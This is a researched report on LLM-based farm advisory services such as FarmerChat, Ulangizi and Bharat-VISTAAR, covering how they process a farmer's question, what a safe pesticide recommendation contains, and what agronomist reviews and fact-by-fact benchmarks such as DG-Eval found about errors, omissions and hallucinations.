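# Failure modes of AI advisory tools for smallholder farmers

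## AI advice services for smallholder farmers and how they work

AI advice services for smallholder farmers are chatbots and telephone lines that answer questions about crops, livestock, pests, weather and market prices. They run on large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and write answers in ordinary language. Governments, charities and companies have opened them to farmers since 2023, mostly in India and sub-Saharan Africa. Many users have difficulty reading and speak a low-resource language, meaning one with little digital text or recorded speech for training AI systems. Few have a second adviser who could catch a mistake. Mistakes can occur at any point between the farmer's spoken question and the spoken reply. Some, such as a wrong pesticide dose, can destroy a season's crop or poison the person spraying the pesticide.

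### Smallholders and the shortage of advisers

A smallholder farmer works a small plot, usually under two hectares, mostly with family labour. Most of the world's more than 570 million farms fit that description, according to *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026), a technical paper on five pilot services in Kenya and India.

Smallholder farmers have traditionally got advice from agricultural extension, the public or charitable service that sends officers to farms. *Can AI give small scale producers the right advice?*, an undated World Bank article, puts the usual ratio at one officer for every 1,000 to 2,000 farmers. Kenyan government reports give one to 1,000, but *Farmer.Chat* (Singh, Wang'ombe and colleagues, 2024) cites ratios up to one to 5,000, against a recommended one to 400. An officer who made four farm visits every working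 day would need about a year to see 1,000 farmers once, but farmers facing a pest outbreak need advice within days.

Lack of money explains much of the shortage. In *Disrupting agricultural advisory utilizing generative AI*, Collis, Kinyua and colleagues (2025) blame insufficient investment in national research and extension systems, and write that most smallholders never deal with an adviser. The World Bank estimates that extension costs around $5 per farmer per year. The same article says that tools combining AI with human advice bring this below $1, but a few lines later it gives today's cost of delivery as about $1.50. Ministries are interested because either figure is well below $5.

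In September 2025, Gregory Gondwe reported for the Associated Press on Alex Maere, a 59-year-old farmer in southern Malawi who used to harvest 850 kilograms of maize a season to support five children. After Cyclone Freddy in 2023, he salvaged 8 kilograms. A chatbot later suggested that he plant potatoes in his altered soil, and he sold more than $800 worth from a plot half the size of a football pitch, which paid the school fees. This advice helped, but bad advice would affect a family that depends so heavily on one harvest just as directly. Without savings or insurance, the family would lose money on the wrong product, lose more of the crop as the pest kept spreading, and then have to buy food that the field should have supplied. Daniel Mvalo, a Malawian technology specialist whom Gondwe interviewed, warned that a misidentified crop disease could lead a farmer to ruin the crop and lose their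 livelihood, though neither he nor Gondwe estimated the size of such a loss.

### The main services

Farmer.Chat, now usually written FarmerChat, belongs to Digital Green, a non-profit previously known for its farming videos. The service started in Kenya in October 2023. A year later, Singh and colleagues, most of them Digital Green staff, counted 15,000 farmers and 300,000 questions in four countries. The service was first offered on messaging apps, but having to type or record a question discouraged many first-time users, so Digital Green moved it to an Android app built around pictures.

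Ulangizi, which means "advisor" in Chichewa, is a WhatsApp chatbot from the charity Opportunity International. Malawi's government has invested in it, and its developers have aligned its answers with the agriculture ministry's guidance. Farmers can type, speak or send a photograph of a sick plant. Many do not own a smartphone, so support agents bring one to village groups. Each agent supports about 150 to 200 farmers. Gondwe reports that waiting for replies to load can take up most of an hour-long meeting.

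Virtual Agronomist, from the company iSDA (Innovative Solutions for Decision Agriculture), has a narrower focus. It uses soil-fertility data to write a fertiliser plan for a particular plot, and also gives general agronomic advice.

India has the largest government AI services for farmers. One of them, Kisan e-Mitra, is a voice chatbot for questions about PM-KISAN, the scheme that pays eligible farmers 6,000 rupees a year. Farmers can ask it who qualifies or whether a payment has arrived. According to Apolitical, a site for public servants, it uses Bhashini, the government's translation platform. Because the chatbot is for questions about the scheme, its traffic is poor evidence about crop advice, although articles on AI in farming often cite it.

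The Indian government launched Bharat-VISTAAR, which gives crop advice, on 17 February 2026, with a telephone number, 155261, for farmers without smartphones. Tech Observer's *Centre Launches AI-Powered Bharat-VISTAAR Platform for Farmers* reported that it started in Hindi and English, with nine more languages planned within six months. At the end of June, *How Bharat-VISTAAR Is Connecting 140M+ Farmers to Smarter Agriculture* (2026), from the government think tank NITI Aayog, still listed only English and Hindi. Linked systems offer some other languages. ChiniMandi's *'Bharat-VISTAAR' launched* lists a Marathi assistant in Maharashtra and a Gujarati one from the dairy cooperative Amul. The Telugu-language newspaper Andhrajyothy reported on 12 November 2026 that the state of Telangana had signed up, with a Telugu website and app due within three weeks and a WhatsApp service within two months.

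The five pilots of the Agricultural Information Exchange Platform (AIEP) matter here because their builders wrote down how they work. The Gates Foundation gave $4 million over two years, the German development agency GIZ ran the programme, and five teams built trial services for Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar between late 2023 and early 2025:

- FarmerChat itself, in a partnership led by Digital Green.
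- dynAg, under the rice research institute IRRI and the maize and wheat centre CIMMYT, for Bihar only.
- Tech4Her, from the Indian farm company DeHaat and the consultancy Dalberg, for women farmers and extension officers.
- A telephone service on the network of the voice-service company Viamo, in both regions.
- A Kenyan WhatsApp bot from Opportunity International and Safaricom's DigiFarm, which grew out of a trial with 150 users in Malawi and joined the programme without funding from it.

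The table gives the most recent public count for each service. The two Indian government figures come from the Press Information Bureau's (PIB) *The New Era of Indian Agriculture and Allied Sectors* (2026) and an agriculture ministry statement quoted by the news site TelecomTalk.

| Service | Operator | Where | Languages and channels | Latest count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FarmerChat | Digital Green | Five countries, including Kenya, India, Ethiopia and Nigeria | Six languages; app and messaging | 460,000 farmers and extension workers, undated (World Bank) |
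| Ulangizi | Opportunity International | Malawi | Chichewa, English; WhatsApp | "Thousands" of farmers, September 2025 (Gondwe) |
| Virtual Agronomist | iSDA | Seven African countries | WhatsApp | 87,000 farmers, February 2025 (Collis and colleagues); 350,000 plots, undated (World Bank) |
| Kisan e-Mitra | Government of India | India | 11 languages; web and mobile | 5.3 million farmers, 9.5 million queries, March 2026 (TelecomTalk) |
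| Bharat-VISTAAR | Government of India | India | Hindi, English, others through linked systems; telephone, app, web chatbot | 300,000 farmers, 7.2 million queries, July 2026 (PIB) |
| AIEP pilots | Five teams under GIZ | Kenya and Bihar | English, Swahili, Hindi; telephone, WhatsApp, apps | Over 800 farmers in a user study (Collis and colleagues) |

These counts measure different things. The number of plots is not the number of farmers, and an extension worker on FarmerChat may pass one answer to dozens of people or to nobody. Bharat-VISTAAR's totals work out at 24 queries per farmer in about five months, which would mean either that farmers use it heavily or that the system logs every turn of a conversation as a query. NITI Aayog's headline claim of more than 140 million farmers "connected" exceeds the 110 million land-owning farmers that the same page gives for the whole country, and it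 does not measure use. *Small AI Transforms Farming in India* (World Bank, 2026) reports that Maharashtra's own chatbot, MahaVISTAAR, passed 3 million downloads within months, but downloads do not show how many farmers use the app.

Kisan e-Mitra's usage figures are also inconsistent. Government reporting put the total at 9.2 million queries by April 2025, with more than 20,000 a day. By December 2025, PIB put the total at 9.3 million and the daily rate at 8,000. The additional 100,000 queries would have taken five days at the earlier rate, but the two totals are eight months apart.

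### One question, step by step

Most of these services share one design. Collis and colleagues illustrate it with an imagined call from a bean farmer in Embu County, Kenya, in a year when the rains are late. She dials the number, hears a short introduction and asks in Swahili, *Ni wakati gani mzuri wa kupanda maharagwe yangu?* (when is the best time to plant my beans?). The service performs eight operations in the five to eight seconds before she hears a reply in Swahili.

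**Speech recognition** turns the recording into text. Wind, a bad line, a regional accent or a local crop name can produce a wrong word, which every later step then uses. The dynAg team added a noise filter before this stage. Several teams also cut out silences, which shortens the wait.

**Translation into English** comes next, because most of the pilots process questions in English and most good agricultural manuals exist only in English. Errors are most likely in the names of crops and pests, which vary from place to place and often have no standard spelling. One Hindi question about mushrooms was translated as a question about mosquitoes.

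**Classification** identifies the type of question. In the Embu case, the software should label it as a question about beans that needs weather data. If it misses the need for weather data, the farmer gets the standard planting date in a year when that date is wrong. The question may also omit details an officer would ask about immediately, such as the variety of bean or whether she can irrigate.

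Weather data comes from an outside provider. The forecast may be wrong, or it may cover too wide an area. Embu County runs from the wet slopes of Mount Kenya down to dry lowland, so a single forecast for the county suits neither area. If the provider's server fails to respond, the model may write a confident answer without a forecast, unless the developers have blocked that.

**Retrieval** ties the answer to agricultural documents. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system fetches passages from a chosen library, and the model then answers from them. Singh and colleagues describe how FarmerChat's software cuts manuals, research papers and video transcripts into chunks, each about one topic, and converts each chunk into a list of numbers called an embedding. Passages with similar meanings get similar embeddings. The software converts the farmer's question in the same way and retrieves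 the chunks whose embeddings are closest. For the Embu farmer, that should be a Kenyan planting calendar for beans.

However, a passage can be close in meaning to the farmer's question and still not apply to her. A calendar for another rainfall zone, or a superseded edition of the right one, may match the question just as closely. The library may also hold nothing about her crop in her district. Most AIEP teams assembled dozens of sources, some more than 100, and qualified staff had to keep checking them for outdated and irrelevant material.

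The language model **writes the answer** using the question, the forecast and the retrieved passages. At this step it can hallucinate, which means producing a fluent statement that is false or unsupported by its sources. For example, it might give a planting week that appears in none of the passages, or combine the week from one passage with the variety from another. RAG makes this less likely and lets the operator choose the model's sources, but Collis and colleagues write that "it is not a full safety mechanism".

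**Translation back into Swahili** can drop a "not", change a unit or replace a technical term with one that has a similar but different meaning, even if the English draft was correct.

**Speech synthesis** reads the result aloud. Telephone answers have to be short, so they tend to leave out conditions and exceptions. For example, "plant next week if at least two good rains have fallen" may be shortened to "plant next week". A caller who mishears a number also has no text to check.

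Small error rates add up over a chain like this. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the eight operations succeeds 95% of the time and that they fail independently. All eight would then succeed in only about 66% of calls. In practice, a language model can correct some errors, since it can often guess the intended word from a garbled transcript. But the remaining errors are hard for the farmer to notice, because the farmer hears only the final recording, which has the same even voice whether or not any operations failed.

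Any extra check on an answer lengthens the wait, and all the AIEP teams struggled to get spoken replies consistently under five seconds. One team cut its average delay by a factor of 25, to just below ten seconds, partly by moving to servers inside the country, so the original average must have been around four minutes. The trend is towards fewer, larger steps. Newer models can translate and reason in one pass for Swahili and Hindi, and some take in and produce speech directly. Merging steps removes hand-overs where errors can arise, but it also removes the written transcript and the English draft, where a reviewer could see what went wrong.

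As a safeguard, MahaVISTAAR also shows farmers where the information in its answers came from. This helps farmers who can read the source and know which institutes to trust, but it is much less useful to callers on basic phones.

### What a safe pesticide recommendation contains

If a recommended planting date is wrong by a week, the farmer may lose some yield. Pesticide advice leaves less room for error, because a safe recommendation has seven parts and a mistake in any one of them can make the whole recommendation unsafe.

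Good advice on treating a crop begins with the correct diagnosis. An insecticide does nothing against a fungus, and sometimes the right recommendation is not to spray at all, for example when yellow leaves come from a lack of nitrogen.

The answer also needs to name a registered active ingredient. The active ingredient is the chemical that kills the pest, as distinct from the product's brand name, and a pesticide is registered when the country's regulator has approved it for a named crop and use. An answer that would be correct in Brazil may be illegal in Kenya, and a product approved for cotton may leave dangerous residues on beans. FarmerChat's library on dairy farming in Kenya includes a table of banned products. Such a table can prevent the worst suggestions, but a product that isn't banned may still not be approved for the farmer's crop.

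Farmers need both the dose, which is the amount of product per area of land, and the dilution, which is the amount per litre of water in the sprayer. Suppose a label calls for 200 millilitres per hectare in 400 litres of water. A farmer with a quarter of a hectare needs 50 millilitres in 100 litres. Her knapsack sprayer holds 16 litres, so she should put 8 millilitres into each full tank and fill it a little over six times. If the answer gives only "50 millilitres", she may reasonably pour all of it into one tank, at about six times the intended strength. Manufacturers also sell the same active ingredient in different concentrations, and a dose meant for a 5% product delivers four times the intended amount if she has a 20% one.

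When to spray depends on the crop's growth stage, the pest's life stage, the weather and the time since the last spraying. Many caterpillars are easy to kill while small but very hard to reach once they have bored into a stem. Rain an hour after spraying washes the pesticide off the leaves, wasting the money spent on it.

Protective clothing means gloves, boots, long sleeves and often a mask, chosen for the product in use. Many smallholders own none of these. An answer that only lists them does not make the job safe for those farmers, and a less toxic product may be the better recommendation.

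The last part is the pre-harvest interval, the minimum number of days between the last spraying and harvest. It protects the people who eat the crop, who on a small farm are often the farmer's children. The interval is hard to keep for vegetables that families pick every few days, and people can't tell by looking at a vegetable that it was picked too early.

A short spoken answer has room for perhaps half of this. It will usually omit the last items on the list, the clothing and the pre-harvest interval, and a farmer who has never heard of that interval won't notice that it is missing.

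### Confidence, escalation and kinds of evidence

No service is right every time, so it matters a good deal how a service handles answers it is uncertain about. A system is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80 in 100 of the diagnoses it rates as 80% certain are correct. Without calibration, neither the farmer nor the operator can tell which answers need checking.

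Escalation means passing a question or a draft answer to a human expert before the farmer acts on it. The expert must know enough to check the answer. Opportunity International's country director calls Patrick Napanja, a support agent in Maere's area, the "human in the loop". Napanja told Gondwe that he used to struggle with some farmers' questions and now uses the app to answer them. He gives people valuable access to the chatbot, but he cannot check its answers to questions he could not answer himself.

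Researchers have gathered several kinds of evidence on how these services perform. Agronomists can review a sample of real answers to estimate how many are wrong and how dangerous the errors are, but the estimate is reliable only if the sample resembles what farmers ask and the reviewers agree with one another. In a benchmark, many models answer the same set of questions and their replies are scored against reference answers. Benchmarks are useful for comparing models, but a high score on typed English questions is weak evidence of how a model will perform in a phone call in Gikuyu. Component tests measure a single stage, such as speech recognition, so they can locate an error but do not show how often it reaches the farmer.

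Incident reports and service records come from actual use, but they are incomplete because a farmer who loses a crop seldom knows whether the advice, the weather or the seed was to blame, and operators mostly publish totals. Tests of refusal and human review measure whether a system declines questions or refers them to a person when it should, and how long the farmer then waits.

Surveys can establish whether farmers understood the advice, liked it and say they followed it, but farmers who cannot check an answer may be satisfied with a wrong one. Measuring the effect on harvests and income requires a field trial that compares farmers who have the service with similar farmers who don't, and even then a good average can hide a few ruined fields. India has the largest public services, but a minister told parliament in July 2026 that the government had made no specific assessment of what AI has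 done for farming, as IndiAgri reported in *AI reaches over 5.28 crore farmers, but Centre yet to assess impact* (2026).

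## What agronomists found when they checked chatbot answers

Agronomists began checking chatbot answers within months of ChatGPT's release. Their assessments have gone from warnings in 2023 to high marks in 2026, but their methods differ too much for the results to be compared directly. Reviewers who checked answers against a herbicide label or a local recommendation generally found more faults than reviewers who gave an overall grade.

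### The 2023 tests of ChatGPT

Asaf Tzachor of Reichman University in Israel led the best-known early review, *Large language models and agricultural extension services*, published in *Nature Food* in 2023. His team tested whether ChatGPT versions 3.5 and 4, which OpenAI has since replaced, could stand in for extension officers in Africa. A 2024 press release from the university, *GPT's inaccuracies in agriculture could lead to crop losses and food crises*, describes two of the tests. When the researchers asked how to control fall armyworm, a caterpillar that attacks maize, the chatbot gave ambiguous advice on pesticides. In answer to questions from Nigerian cassava growers, it suggested herbicides but got the timing wrong, which would have damaged the crop.

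Koo, a member of the team, describes the cassava answers differently in *Can we trust AI to generate agricultural extension advisories?* He calls them "not technically inaccurate" but too generic, because they ignored the crop's growth stage, or impractical, because they recommended materials that farmers might not be able to afford. Both accounts could be true if the chatbot recommended spraying without specifying a growth stage, which one reader would call incomplete and another wrong. Either way, the farmer could injure young cassava plants. Koo also calls the work a "quick experiment", and neither account gives an error rate, so the study is good evidence that such errors occurred in 2023 but not of how common they were.

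A more careful test took place in Kano State, northern Nigeria. Ibrahim, Senthilkumar and Saito (2024), in *Evaluating responses by ChatGPT to farmers’ questions on irrigated lowland rice cultivation*, asked 107 rice growers what they would like to ask an extension agent, and merged the replies into 32 questions. They put these to ChatGPT on 10 August 2023. Six extension agents also wrote answers, three of them with access to extension materials. Four local rice experts rated all seven answers to each question for quality and local relevance, from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good), without knowing who wrote each one.

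ChatGPT averaged 3.8, against 3.2 for the agents without materials and 3.3 for those with them. It earned the top mark 40% of the time, compared with 6% and 8% for the two groups of agents. But 18% of its marks were poor or very poor, about the same as the agents' 17% and 12%, and the differences were not statistically significant. ChatGPT also tended to fail on different questions from the agents. It scored 4.8 on stem borers and on weed management, which call for general knowledge, and did worst on several questions that had a specific local answer. The table shows the five answers in which Ibrahim and colleagues found inaccurate information, with both agent averages where the two groups differed.

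| Question | Example from the agents | ChatGPT | Agents' mark | ChatGPT's mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed for transplanted rice | 35–40 kg per hectare | 80–120 kg per hectare | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Dry-season planting, direct-seeded rice | Third week of January to second week of February | November to December | 3.8, 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Seedlings per planting hole | 2–3 | 2–3 in the wet season, 3–4 in the dry | 4.0, 4.3 | 3.0 |
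| Fertiliser practice | Four 50 kg bags of compound fertiliser per hectare, then two of urea | Soil test, then several applications | 3.0, 2.8 | 2.3 |
| Financial support for buying chemicals | None | Various government programmes | 2.8, 3.0 | 2.8 |

A farmer with half a hectare who followed ChatGPT's seed rate would need 40 to 60 kilograms of seed instead of about 20. The experts still gave that answer an average mark halfway between "poor" and "acceptable".

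Ibrahim and colleagues advised farmers not to use the chatbot directly, and suggested that extension agents use it to draft replies and then correct them. This approach depends on the agents catching the errors, but all six agents rated ChatGPT's answers better than their own.

### Higher marks for later models

The most favourable review comes from the AIEP pilots in Kenya and Bihar. Agronomists in the two countries helped Collis and colleagues assemble 114 questions in English. The agronomists chose some themselves, and the rest were common questions from the 28,896 that users had asked the pilot services. For each question they wrote a golden answer, a reference for scoring systems. Several language models answered the questions, and agronomists rated the replies for factual correctness, comprehensiveness, relevance, actionability (whether a farmer could act on them) and intelligibility.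 They rated the models very highly, with no statistically significant difference between them. The results appeared in January 2026, so the models date from 2025 or earlier.

The questions were in written English, so the ratings do not cover speech recognition or translation. It is also unclear why the ratings did not differ between models. The models may have been equally good, or the marks may have been too close to the top of the scale to show differences. Collis and colleagues write that finer comparisons will need more precise questions and measures.

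*Can AI Teach Farmers?*, by Durgude of the Borlaug Institute for South Asia, compares crop calendars from four chatbots with standard agronomic practice. The recommended sowing date was 30 March. ChatGPT suggested 1 March, DeepSeek 15 March, Gemini 1 April and a chatbot called Julious 15 April. Durgude names DeepSeek as the closest, but its date was fifteen days off and Gemini's only two. He also found that some chatbots recommended too much nitrogen and too little phosphorus and potassium. They often left out split application, which means giving fertiliser in several smaller doses so that the crop takes up more and less washes away. The article is undated, and Durgude does not name the crop, the model versions or the graders. It illustrates how much chatbots can differ on a sowing date, but its ranking of them deserves little weight.

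Four American weed scientists were harsher still in GROW's *Battle of the Bots*, an undated article from a weed-management network. They put 24 questions to ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and ExtensionBot, a non-profit chatbot that aims to draw only on material from American extension institutions, and marked each answer from 0 (poor) to 3 (excellent). ChatGPT came first with 60% of the available marks, and the others scored between 51% and 56%. ChatGPT's average mark was therefore 1.8, a little below "good".

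The three general chatbots scored only 19% to 33% on questions about herbicide labels, and ExtensionBot scored 43%. The questions were about American farming, on which there is far more English text than on farming in Malawi or Bihar, so the low scores are hard to attribute to a shortage of information. Michael Flessner, one of the graders, suspects the problem is too much information, because the internet holds many versions of each label and only the one on the container applies.

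### Five kinds of error

**Invented facts** are the most familiar kind of error. *General-purpose AI models can generate actionable knowledge on agroecological crop protection* (Wyckhuys, 2025) tested how the free versions of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 summarised research on non-chemical control of nine pests, weeds and plant diseases between 20 June and 5 July 2025. DeepSeek described a virus that attacks the silverleaf whitefly and supplied references for it, but scientists know of no such virus. Both chatbots listed a microbe called *Nosema bombycis* as controlling up to 87% of whiteflies, although no researcher has reported that it affects them. ChatGPT also gave figures for how well reduced tillage controls bollworm in the laboratory, although tillage is done only in fields.

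A farmer who relied on one of these treatments would lose time while the pest multiplied. But both chatbots got the broad picture right, including that the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* is effective against diamondback moth. Wyckhuys asked for detailed literature summaries, which encourage chatbots to make up references, so they may fabricate less when answering farmers' ordinary questions.

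**Advice that is correct for another region** is harder to catch, because the product or practice exists. In June 2024, UC Weed Science's *Be Wary of Relying on Chat GPT for Agricultural Questions* described an informal test in which ChatGPT listed six insecticides as registered against armyworms in California rice. Rice growers there use only one of them. The rest were not used in the state, not used against armyworms or no longer on sale. ChatGPT's November planting date for Kano may be the same kind of error, although Ibrahim and colleagues do not trace its source. An agronomist can spot these mistakes only by knowing the local recommendations and what the local regulator has approved, so a reviewer from another country could easily miss them.

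Koo's main complaint about the cassava answers was that they were **too vague to act on**. In a typical example from the California test, ChatGPT told growers to use herbicides "at the appropriate timing and application rates". This is accurate, and a grower with the label could follow it, but a farmer who can't read the label, or who bought the chemical in an unmarked bottle, still doesn't know how much to use.

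An answer can be **missing a safety step** even if every sentence in it is true. The American graders asked whether clethodim, a herbicide that kills grasses, could be used in alfalfa. All four chatbots correctly answered yes, but none told the user to read the label, and each left out important conditions, such as the grasses that clethodim does not control or the risk that mixing it with another product will weaken it. On a smallholding, the equivalent omissions would include protective clothing and the pre-harvest interval. None of these reviews reports how often the answers left those out, which is a serious gap in the evidence.

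**Advice unsuited to the farmer's means** includes the expensive cassava inputs and, arguably, the soil test that ChatGPT recommended in Kano. The fullest study of this problem, *How accurately do the large language models (LLMs) powering chatbots respond* (2025), concerns women farmers in India. Magalhaes, Singaraju and Koo tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B, Jamba 1.5 Large and Nova Pro 1.0 for the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI). Their questions covered equality between men and women, women's particular needs in farming, and the formal and informal rules that limit them. They described the answers in words and did not score them. According to the first version of the study, *Assessment of how well Large Language Models (LLMs) answer questions*, they set every model to low randomness, which makes its replies more repeatable.

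Answers from all five models stated that being a good farmer has nothing to do with gender, but they were weaker on practical obstacles. They often stated that women "can" obtain land and inputs, in a country where women are barely 14% of landowners among rural landowning households. Claude's answer dismissed informal rules against women because they are "not legal", which does not help a woman whose village enforces them. When asked how to reduce women's workload, GPT-4o, Claude and Llama mainly recommended hand weeders and basic seed planters, while the reviewers would have preferred power weeders and motorised sprayers.

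Koo, who worked on both this study and the cassava test, objected in the cassava test to materials that farmers might not be able to afford. Here he and his colleagues objected to tools that were too basic. Both objections are reasonable. Recommending a power weeder only helps a woman who can borrow one from a farmers' group or buy one with a subsidy. The questions did not include that information, so no answer could have been right both for women who could get one and for women who couldn't.

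### Why reviewers approve flawed answers

An overall grade rewards good writing. In the Kano test, ChatGPT's answers averaged 335 words and the extension agents' about 10. The experts did not know who had written each answer, but one long, orderly essay is easy to pick out among six short notes. Longer answers also give graders more correct statements to credit. If a pesticide answer identifies the pest, names a registered product and explains when to spray, a busy reviewer might well mark it "good" even if it gives ten times the correct dose. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (2026) describes a stricter method that checks answers against individual facts from experts, so that a wrong dose counts as an error however good the rest is.

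The test questions also lack details about the farmer's field. The AIEP agronomists found it difficult to write non-trivial questions with one answer that was correct everywhere. The right advice often depends on what the farmer grew before, how much fertiliser she has already applied, and which inputs she can find and afford. Without those details, a reviewer has no grounds for calling a sensible general answer wrong, so it deserves a high mark even though it may be wrong for the farmer who receives it.

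Researchers sometimes make the questions easier too. Ibrahim and colleagues reworded theirs to include the location and production system, whereas a farmer on the phone may just ask what will kill the grass in her rice. An extension officer would reply with questions of his own, but the IFPRI team tested only each model's first reply. In *Asking the right question*, Jones-Garcia, Singaraju and colleagues (2026) instead used adversarial testing, writing questions to provoke failures. The tests exposed blind spots about gender and local circumstances, and the team's work with extension officers showed the diagnostic reasoning that a single exchange with a chatbot lacks.

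Omissions are hard to notice because the reviewer has to remember what should have been there. The weed scientists could compare an answer with the herbicide label, which probably helps explain the low marks they gave. Reviewers without such a document may judge only what the answer includes. In late 2024 CABI, an international agricultural organisation, tested a prototype chatbot with about 80 extension officers, agro-dealers and others at workshops in Kenya and India. The PlantwisePlus Blog reports "lots of positive feedback" but no count of wrong or incomplete answers. This feedback suggests that people liked the tool, but it is weak evidence that the advice was safe.

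Experts also disagree about what counts as good advice. Wyckhuys, who studies non-chemical pest control, criticises iSDA's Virtual Agronomist for promoting insecticide-coated seed and neonicotinoid sprays, which he considers far from best practice. A reviewer who cared mainly about yield might approve the same recommendations.

Finally, a grade applies only to the answer the reviewer saw. Bill Curran, another of the American graders, found that ChatGPT sometimes gave a couple of wrong answers before a correct one. A reviewer who sees only the correct answer can't tell whether the next farmer will get a correct one too.

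### Whether newer models are better

A simpler, plausible explanation for the high marks in the AIEP test is that the models had improved. According to its own output, the version of ChatGPT that answered the Kano questions had no information from after September 2021, whereas many chatbots can now search the web. In Wyckhuys's test, DeepSeek, which had web access, listed 1.6 to 2.4 times as many control methods as ChatGPT and gave more consistent estimates of how much less effective those methods are in the field than in the laboratory. Wyckhuys acknowledges that some of the additional material may have been invented.

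Expert reviews published in 2026 are few, and they lag behind the latest models. In April, Vegetable Growers News (2026) reported on a Penn State Extension test of chatbots on questions about greenhouse cucumbers. Paid services such as Grok 3 and premium ChatGPT generally did better than free ones, which suggests that stronger models give better farming advice. However, the free version of Gemini was also among the best. The researchers found "significant limitations" even in the top performers, but Grok 3 was already more than a year old when the report was published. The Center for Digital Agriculture (2026) at the University of Illinois now leads a consortium that runs a benchmarking service, AI AgriBench, because users had no systematic way to assess these tools.

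Better models should invent fewer facts, and web access should help with local recommendations where someone has published them. These improvements will help less when a farmer's question leaves out her budget or what she has already sprayed, unless the chatbot asks for those details.

The AIEP ratings probably reflect some real progress, but they can't show how much, because earlier chatbots also got high marks. In 2023, ChatGPT outscored the Kano extension agents despite recommending at least twice the correct amount of seed. None of these reviews had the same experts mark old and new models' answers to the same questions. The 32 Kano questions and the original marks are published, so repeating that test with a current model would take little work.

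## Benchmark tests of pesticide and fertiliser advice

Two teams published benchmarks in 2026 that check each recommendation in an answer instead of grading the answer as a whole. In March, Digital Green, which runs FarmerChat, released results for English questions from the Indian state of Bihar. In June, three researchers at North South University in Dhaka released a Bengali benchmark built from official farming publications in Bangladesh. Both teams found that models left out much of the recommended advice and sometimes gave a chemical or dose that the reference contradicted or didn't support, but they disagree about which failure is worse.

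### How fact-by-fact scoring works

Digital Green's method, DG-Eval, compares a chatbot's answer with facts that experts have approved. According to *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory*, four experts, including extension officers and agronomists, corrected chatbot answers to questions from FarmerChat users. A language model then split each corrected answer, called a "golden answer", into "golden facts", which are single instructions with details such as the amount and timing. The 11,966 golden answers produced 110,723 facts, about nine per answer.

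Two experts independently scored a fifth of the answers. They agreed more than 90% of the time on doses and application rates, but less often on timing and on whether to use organic or chemical methods. Doses suit this kind of test well because experts mostly accept the same reference answer.

To score a new answer, a language model splits it into facts too, and matches them to the golden facts by meaning. "Three weeks after transplanting" matches "21 days after transplanting", but "apply urea after transplanting" does not match an instruction that also gives the amount and the date. DG-Eval then reports four measures:

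- **Recall** is the share of the golden facts that the answer covers.
- **Precision** is the share of the facts in the answer that match a golden fact.
- **F1** combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is low if either one is low.
- A **contradiction** is a fact in the answer that conflicts with a golden fact, such as a different dose, or advice to do something that the experts advise against.

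One of Digital Green's examples concerns urea, a nitrogen fertiliser. The golden answer contains five facts: the amount (120 kg per hectare of rice), the split into two doses, the timing of the first dose (21 days after transplanting), the timing of the second (45 days after) and the need for moist soil. Suppose a chatbot tells the farmer to apply 120 kg per hectare, give the first dose after three weeks, and weed the field beforehand. This answer covers two of the five golden facts, and two of its three facts match the golden answer. The table compares it with two worse versions.

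| Chatbot's answer | Recall | Precision | F1 | Contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 kg; first dose after three weeks; weed first | 40% | 67% | 50% | 0 |
| No amount; first dose after three weeks; weed first | 20% | 50% | 29% | 0 |
| 1,200 kg; first dose after three weeks; weed first | 20% | 33% | 25% | 1 |

An answer that leaves out the amount and one that gives ten times the correct amount have the same recall and nearly the same F1. Only the contradiction count clearly distinguishes them, so a service that publishes only F1 tells farmers' organisations very little about dangerous doses.

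The weeding advice may be sound, but it lowers precision because the experts did not mention it. Low precision therefore means that many of an answer's statements are not in the golden answer. Some may be false and others just extra.

### The Bihar results

Digital Green used DG-Eval to measure the effect of fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a chosen set of examples. It fine-tuned several models, including GPT-4o Mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and tested them on 1,197 questions kept out of the training data. The table gives some of the results.

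| Model | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini, original | 26.2% | 64.3% | 37.2% |
| GPT-4o Mini, fine-tuned on 12,000 expert-corrected examples | 50.3% | 53.3% | 51.8% |
| GPT-4o Mini, fine-tuned on 130,000 mixed examples | 43.8% | 66.2% | 52.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, original | 42.1% | 56.2% | 48.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, original | 13.4% | 94.2% | 23.5% |

With the expert-corrected examples, GPT-4o Mini's recall rose from 26.2% to 50.3% and its precision fell from 64.3% to 53.3%. Both changes are statistically significant. For a typical answer with nine golden facts, the model went from covering two or three to covering four or five, so it still missed about half of what the experts wanted the farmer to know.

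Fine-tuned models stated about 40% more facts per answer, but with lower precision, meaning that a larger share of those facts matched nothing in the golden answer. These figures imply that the number of unmatched facts per answer rose by roughly 80%. Digital Green describes the additions as occasional and "marginally relevant" but does not count how many were false.

Fine-tuning doesn't always reduce precision. Training on the 130,000 mixed examples, some of them machine-generated, raised recall to 43.8% and left precision slightly above the original model's. But training on a mixture of 62,000 examples cut recall to 23.6%, below the original model's. Digital Green suspects that the medium-sized mixtures contained enough machine-generated material to pull the model away from the experts' answers, but too little for it to learn reliable patterns. It has not tested this explanation.

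The test also favours the fine-tuned models because their training examples and the test questions came from the same pool of expert answers. A model can improve its recall by learning which points these experts usually mention. A blind comparison provides some independent support for the fine-tuned models. Four agronomists preferred the fine-tuned GPT-4o Mini's answer to the original model's for 203 of 308 questions, although they had to pick one of the two and only one agronomist judged each question.

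The fine-tuned GPT-4o Mini had an average F1 of 61.1% on irrigation, 56.2% on pests, 51.0% on plant nutrition and 49.9% on diseases. It did worst on harvest timing, with an F1 of only 22.7% for vegetables. The test had 211 questions in 19 groups, or about 11 per group, which is too few for fine comparisons. The weak result for vegetables is still a concern because farmers already find it hard to observe the pre-harvest interval for these crops.

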